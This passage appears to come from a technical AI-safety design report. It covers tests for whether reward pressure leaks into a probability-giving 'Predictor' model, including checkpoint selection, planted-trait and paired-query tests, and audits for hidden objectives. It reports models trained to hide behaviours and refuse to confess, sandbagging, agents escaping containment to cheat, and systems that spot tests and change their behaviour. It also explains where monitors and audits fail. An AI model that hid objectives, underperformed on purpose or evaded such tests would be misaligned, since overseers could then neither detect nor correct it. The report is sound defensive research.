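Recording released values reduces the drift most, because a Predictor that has learned f can find all three solutions whichever one its predecessor published. A builder can also choose some questions for which the Scaffold never publishes forecasts, and compare each generation's answers to them with its answers to similar questions whose forecasts are published. If only the answers to the published questions drift between generations, the forecasts are probably influencing later training data, and the builder should leave the records of those questions out of training until the Predictor can account for the effect of each release.

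## Selecting checkpoints and testing for leaks

Even if builders keep reward out of every gradient, they still have to choose which version of the Predictor to deploy. Training runs save many checkpoints, and builders usually also compare several learning rates and data mixtures. If they keep the version that helps the whole system complete the most tasks, they apply outcome pressure to the Predictor without computing a gradient.

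### How the pressure grows

Suppose 1 candidate in 100 underestimates harm, so the Scaffold allows more actions and the system completes more tasks than with any sound candidate. A candidate chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. Choosing by task success selects a faulty candidate whenever the pool contains one, and the probability that it does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n independent candidates.

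| Candidates compared | Chance of picking a faulty one | Limit on divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.40 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.93 |
| 200 | 87% | 4.30 |

The last column, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper limit on how far choosing the best of n can shift the distribution of results, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits the formula to Beirami and others and warns that more draws can expose rarer errors in the scorer. Going from 50 candidates to 200 raises the limit by about half but more than doubles the risk. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this divergence an inadequate measure of optimization because reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n selection.

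Neighbouring checkpoints from one run tend to share faults, so 200 of them may count as far fewer independent candidates. Separate runs with different settings are closer to independent. If an engineer studies the task results of one batch of runs before designing the next, the engineer's design choices are also part of the selection rule.

The same pressure applies to text that a builder tunes, such as the contextualizer's instructions. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's approval rate for a model's rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

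*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that best-of-N selection can degrade calibration even if the verifier makes no errors. The result assumes that the scorer never prefers the less confident of two acceptable answers. It applies to selecting outputs, but ranking checkpoints by a similar score should have a similar effect.

### What to select on instead

Bengio and colleagues allow checkpoint selection only by metrics computed from the fixed dataset. The natural choice is log loss on held-out contextualized records, with calibration as a second check. Calibration alone is not enough, because a Predictor that assigns a probability of 0.6 to every compound can be perfectly calibrated even when the data could be used to distinguish between them.

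A forbidden score is still forbidden when it is computed on held-out data. *PragReST* (2026), a method for training models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint at every step and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a fresh set of questions, as graded by the same correctness judge that supplies the training reward. This prevents hand-picking and keeps the test benchmarks out of the choice, but selecting a Predictor this way would add another round of reward pressure.

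A builder may lose little by keeping the final checkpoint instead of selecting one. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 75 training runs in which the researchers chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the evaluation questions. That checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points on that half and by 0.05 on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. These were fine-tuning runs scored on accuracy, and a long run from random weights might behave differently. Still, fixing the stopping point in advance and keeping the last checkpoint is a sensible default. A builder who compares checkpoints should choose one using half of the records and report its loss on the other half.

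### Using a leak test without training against it

Safety tests can become selection criteria too. The forum essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90 per cent of the time. Aligned models pass a test 90 per cent of the time and misaligned ones 10 per cent. If the developer adds the test to the training loss, about 10 per cent of the models that pass would be aligned, according to the essay, because training teaches misaligned models to evade the test. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass are aligned, by Bayes' rule.

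A commenter objected that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Likewise, candidates trained on the same contaminated dataset may all leak. If they do, and the test misses 10 per cent of leaks, a builder who trains 20 candidates has an 88 per cent chance that at least one will pass. After a failure, the builder should therefore find and close the leak's route before training again, and should count every attempt. A reply to the essay, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. It therefore makes sense to reserve some tests for the final Predictor.

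### The test sequence

The order below starts with cheap tests of the machinery and moves on to tests of behaviour.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden gradients | Reward changing the Predictor's weights directly | Leaks through data, inherited weights or selection |
| Provenance log | Known reward-trained sources | Unlabelled model-written text, and false or missing entries |
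| Comparison with a twin | Widespread overconfidence | Rare errors, and faults that both versions share |
| Epistemic-caution failure set | Confident errors, including harm estimates that are far too low | Less confident errors, and queries unlike the sample |
| Planted trait | An open route from the reasoner to the Predictor | Traits that spread differently from the planted one |
| Paired queries | Sensitivity to what an answer would bring about | Goals that the pairs don't touch |

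The gradient test is the single reward step from the checklist for shared networks. A program should run it after every code change and at intervals during training. GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, so if every response in the test batch earns the same reward, the reward gradient is zero everywhere and the test passes even with no boundary in place. The program should therefore also confirm that the reasoner's own gradient is not zero.

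A provenance log records where every weight file and training record came from. Each entry gives the item's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does), the files it was made from, and the loss or rule that produced it. Rewards may reach the Predictor only through permitted forms, such as a proof accepted by an independent checker, and a program can search the log for any other path. Entries for selected checkpoints should also include the selection criterion and the number of candidates. Without these, an auditor who sees one checkpoint with a good log loss can't tell that the builder chose it from 200 by task success.

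### Comparing the Predictor with a twin

The twin is a second Predictor with the same architecture, starting weights, records and training order, but no contact with the reasoner. The builder compares the two on recorded outcomes excluded from both models' training. Training several twins with different random seeds shows how much clean Predictors differ by chance.

Suppose the Predictor gives 0.95 instead of 0.6 on a fraction f of queries and matches its twin on the rest. Each affected query lowers its log score by 0.556 points on average. Detecting the difference with 80 per cent probability at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires about 47/f outcomes, which is 4,700 if 1 query in 100 is affected and 47 million if 1 in a million is. The comparison therefore works well for detecting general overconfidence but poorly for detecting a few dangerous verdicts.

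### Setting a threshold for confident errors

The epistemic-caution failure set, Definition 4.2 in the 2026 design, is the set of confident errors introduced earlier, those where

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ.

A builder can choose the tolerance ρ to fit the Scaffold. Suppose no released answer should carry more than a 1 per cent chance of harm. At ρ = 0.01, the set includes the harm queries for which the Predictor's probability is below 0.5 per cent and the posterior is above 1 per cent. If the Scaffold releases an answer only when the Predictor's probability of harm is below 0.5 per cent, the set includes the harm query for every release that breaks the 1 per cent limit.

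Bengio and colleagues also define a finite version, in which at most a share ε of deployment queries may fall in the set. To test ε = 0.1 per cent, the builder needs queries with known posteriors. Simulated worlds with an explicit prior can provide them. If none of 3,000 randomly drawn queries fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. This result applies to deployment only to the extent that the simulated queries resemble real ones.

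The builder knows the outcomes of real queries but not their correct posteriors, so has to check them in groups. Among 10,000 queries with a reported probability of harm below 0.5 per cent, fewer than 50 harms should occur. But if 9,500 of those queries carry almost no risk and the other 500 carry a 5 per cent risk, about 25 harms will occur, and the group will pass despite containing 500 members of the failure set. Splitting the group by subject and type of harm makes this masking less likely.

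### A planted-trait test with numbers

A planted-trait test checks the whole pipeline. The builder gives the reasoner a harmless habit, runs the full training procedure, and looks for the habit in the resulting Predictor. The habit must be one that a Predictor can show, such as overrating the chance that an unidentified animal is an otter. The builder should instil it with rewards, because a habit that comes from a prompt may spread differently.

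The numbers in this example are illustrative. The builder trains two Predictors in the same way, except that one has contact with a reasoner rewarded for favouring otters and the other with an ordinary reasoner. Both then answer 2,000 questions in which the evidence fits five animals equally well, one of them an otter.

| | Ordinary reasoner | Otter-favouring reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
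| Otter ranked first | 400 | 470 |
| Rate | 20.0% | 23.5% |

The difference is 3.5 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8/2,000 + 0.235 × 0.765/2,000) = 0.013,

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 6.1 points. Before the test, the builder had decided that a lower limit above zero would count as a leak. Otherwise, an upper limit below 2 points would count as a pass, and any other result would call for more data. The pipeline has leaked, and the builder should not deploy a Predictor from it until the route is found and closed.

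If the second Predictor had ranked the otter first 410 times, the interval would have run from −2.0 to 3.0 points. The pipeline would not have passed, because the data would still have been compatible with a 3-point leak. With about 8,400 questions per Predictor, a pipeline with no leak would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of passing.

The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, but two training runs can also differ by chance. The builder should therefore repeat the experiment with several pairs of runs. If five pairs gave differences of 3.5, 2.0, 4.5, 3.0 and 4.0 points, the mean would be 3.4, with an interval from 2.2 to 4.6 that also reflects variation between runs.

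A pass means little unless the test can detect a real leak. To check that it can, the builder can deliberately train another test Predictor on the reasoner's raw output. If the otter bias doesn't appear even then, its absence elsewhere is not reassuring. Testing one trait is also not enough, because some animal preferences spread in the subliminal-learning experiments and others didn't. Even passing with several traits doesn't rule out the transfer of a goal that the reasoner developed over long training.

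### Queries that differ only in their consequences

Releasing a probability can't change a fact that is already settled, so the builder can use such facts to test for leaks. For example, the builder asks twice whether a compound inhibited an enzyme in last week's assay, supplying the same evidence each time. In one version, a probability above 0.5 will bring the Predictor's developers more computing power. In the other, nobody will see the answer. The two probabilities should be equal.

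The wording must not provide evidence about the compound. An offer of computing power might suggest that somebody already thinks the compound is promising, so the context should state that a lottery assigned the consequence. The builder can then average the difference in log-odds over many pairs. A shift of 0.1 would move a probability of 0.60 to about 0.62. Reversing the reward so that a low answer brings the computing power helps separate a preference for the reward from a reaction to its mention.

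Questions about the future are harder, because the right answer may depend on what the Scaffold releases. To test consequence-invariance on a small scale, the builder needs a symmetry, such as two fictional towns with identical descriptions and interchangeable names. If a forecast would send investment to one of them, swapping the names throughout the query should leave the probability unchanged.

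### How often audits find hidden objectives

The tests so far look for a known trait or a specified kind of error. An auditor may also have to look for an objective that nobody has described. In a 2025 study by Marks and others, three of four human teams found a reward-hacking objective that the researchers had hidden in a model. In another 2025 study, by Taylor and others, black-box access (seeing only a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

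Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, cite both results and test automated auditors on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour is especially relevant to synthetic traces because the model inserts messages about AI welfare into its output only when it believes it is generating training data.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

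| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and many generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and prompts that make the model write the user's turns | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Success depended heavily on how the models had been trained to acquire and hide their behaviours. The average across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group, which had learned its behaviours from documents describing them, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

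Extra tools sometimes misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often falsely reported being misaligned, and the investigator followed these false leads. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into interpretable features.

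At these rates, a clean audit is fairly weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose a builder starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of one. If the audit would find it 58 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, a clean result lowers that estimate to 4.5 per cent. If the audit would find it only 22.2 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to 8 per cent. A stronger investigator might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

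The results also come from chat models, whereas a Predictor returns only probabilities and can't confess in conversation. However, its builder can compare it with its twin. Minder and others, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning revealed the subject of the training much better than prompting did. Comparing the Predictor with its twin might similarly show an auditor where to look.

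### Searching loss bands for dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues propose a test of the safety theorem's assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar loss. Researchers would independently initialize and train many Predictors, sort them into narrow bands by loss, and use red-teaming or adversarial search to look for dangerous ones, especially in the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute the assumption for that band.

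The search can refute a safety claim but not certify one. Suppose the claim is that fewer than one in a billion Predictors within a band are dangerous. If that were true, the chance of finding a dangerous Predictor in 10,000 random draws from the band would be at most 1 in 100,000, so finding even one would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding none would put the 95 per cent upper limit on the dangerous fraction at about 3 in 10,000, which is 300,000 times the claimed rate. Confirming the claim at the same confidence level would take about 3 billion draws without a dangerous Predictor.

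The draws also have to represent the population that the theorem's rarity term covers, which is randomly initialized networks. These almost never have a low loss, so Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that sample systems at a chosen energy level. Finding dangerous Predictors among trained networks would weaken the safety case, whether they were common to begin with or training had favoured them.

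Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* cautions that enough optimization pressure might make any model look misaligned. An adversarial search that adjusts a Predictor's weights until it becomes dangerous shows that such a Predictor exists, but not how common such Predictors are. Researchers should therefore count only Predictors they sampled without regard to danger, and use adversarial search only to find queries that expose the dangerous ones.

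The paper also suggests a test of whether training favours dangerous Predictors. Researchers would take Predictors with matched losses, label those that fail a stand-in test for danger, and check whether gradient size, loss curvature or the optimizer's state predicts the label. If a certain range of curvature made failure 20 times as likely, an optimizer that favoured that range could raise the share of dangerous Predictors by up to a factor of 20. Finding no such link would support the safety argument only for the features and the kind of danger tested. Both proposals need approximations, because computing either the loss J or true danger requires the posterior.

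### Predictors that recognize tests

Behavioural evidence is weaker if the model can tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. This risk is greater when a reward-trained reasoner has influenced the Predictor. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection.

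If a biased Predictor recognized 90 per cent of the otter questions as a test and answered those without bias, the 3.5-point difference would shrink to 0.35 points, and detecting it would take about 100 times as many questions. The planted-trait test may be less exposed to this problem than the paired queries, which openly mention a reward, because hiding a harmless trait would gain the Predictor little. But a Predictor that shows the otter bias could still hide a bias in its harm verdicts.

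The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it would have to recognize each test from that query alone. A builder can make this harder by drawing test queries from ordinary deployment, removing identifiers, and choosing at random which answers to check against later outcomes. The builder can use those outcomes to withdraw the Predictor under a rule fixed in advance, but must not use them to choose among several Predictors. The gradient test and the provenance log don't depend on the Predictor's behaviour, so a Predictor that recognizes tests can't weaken them.
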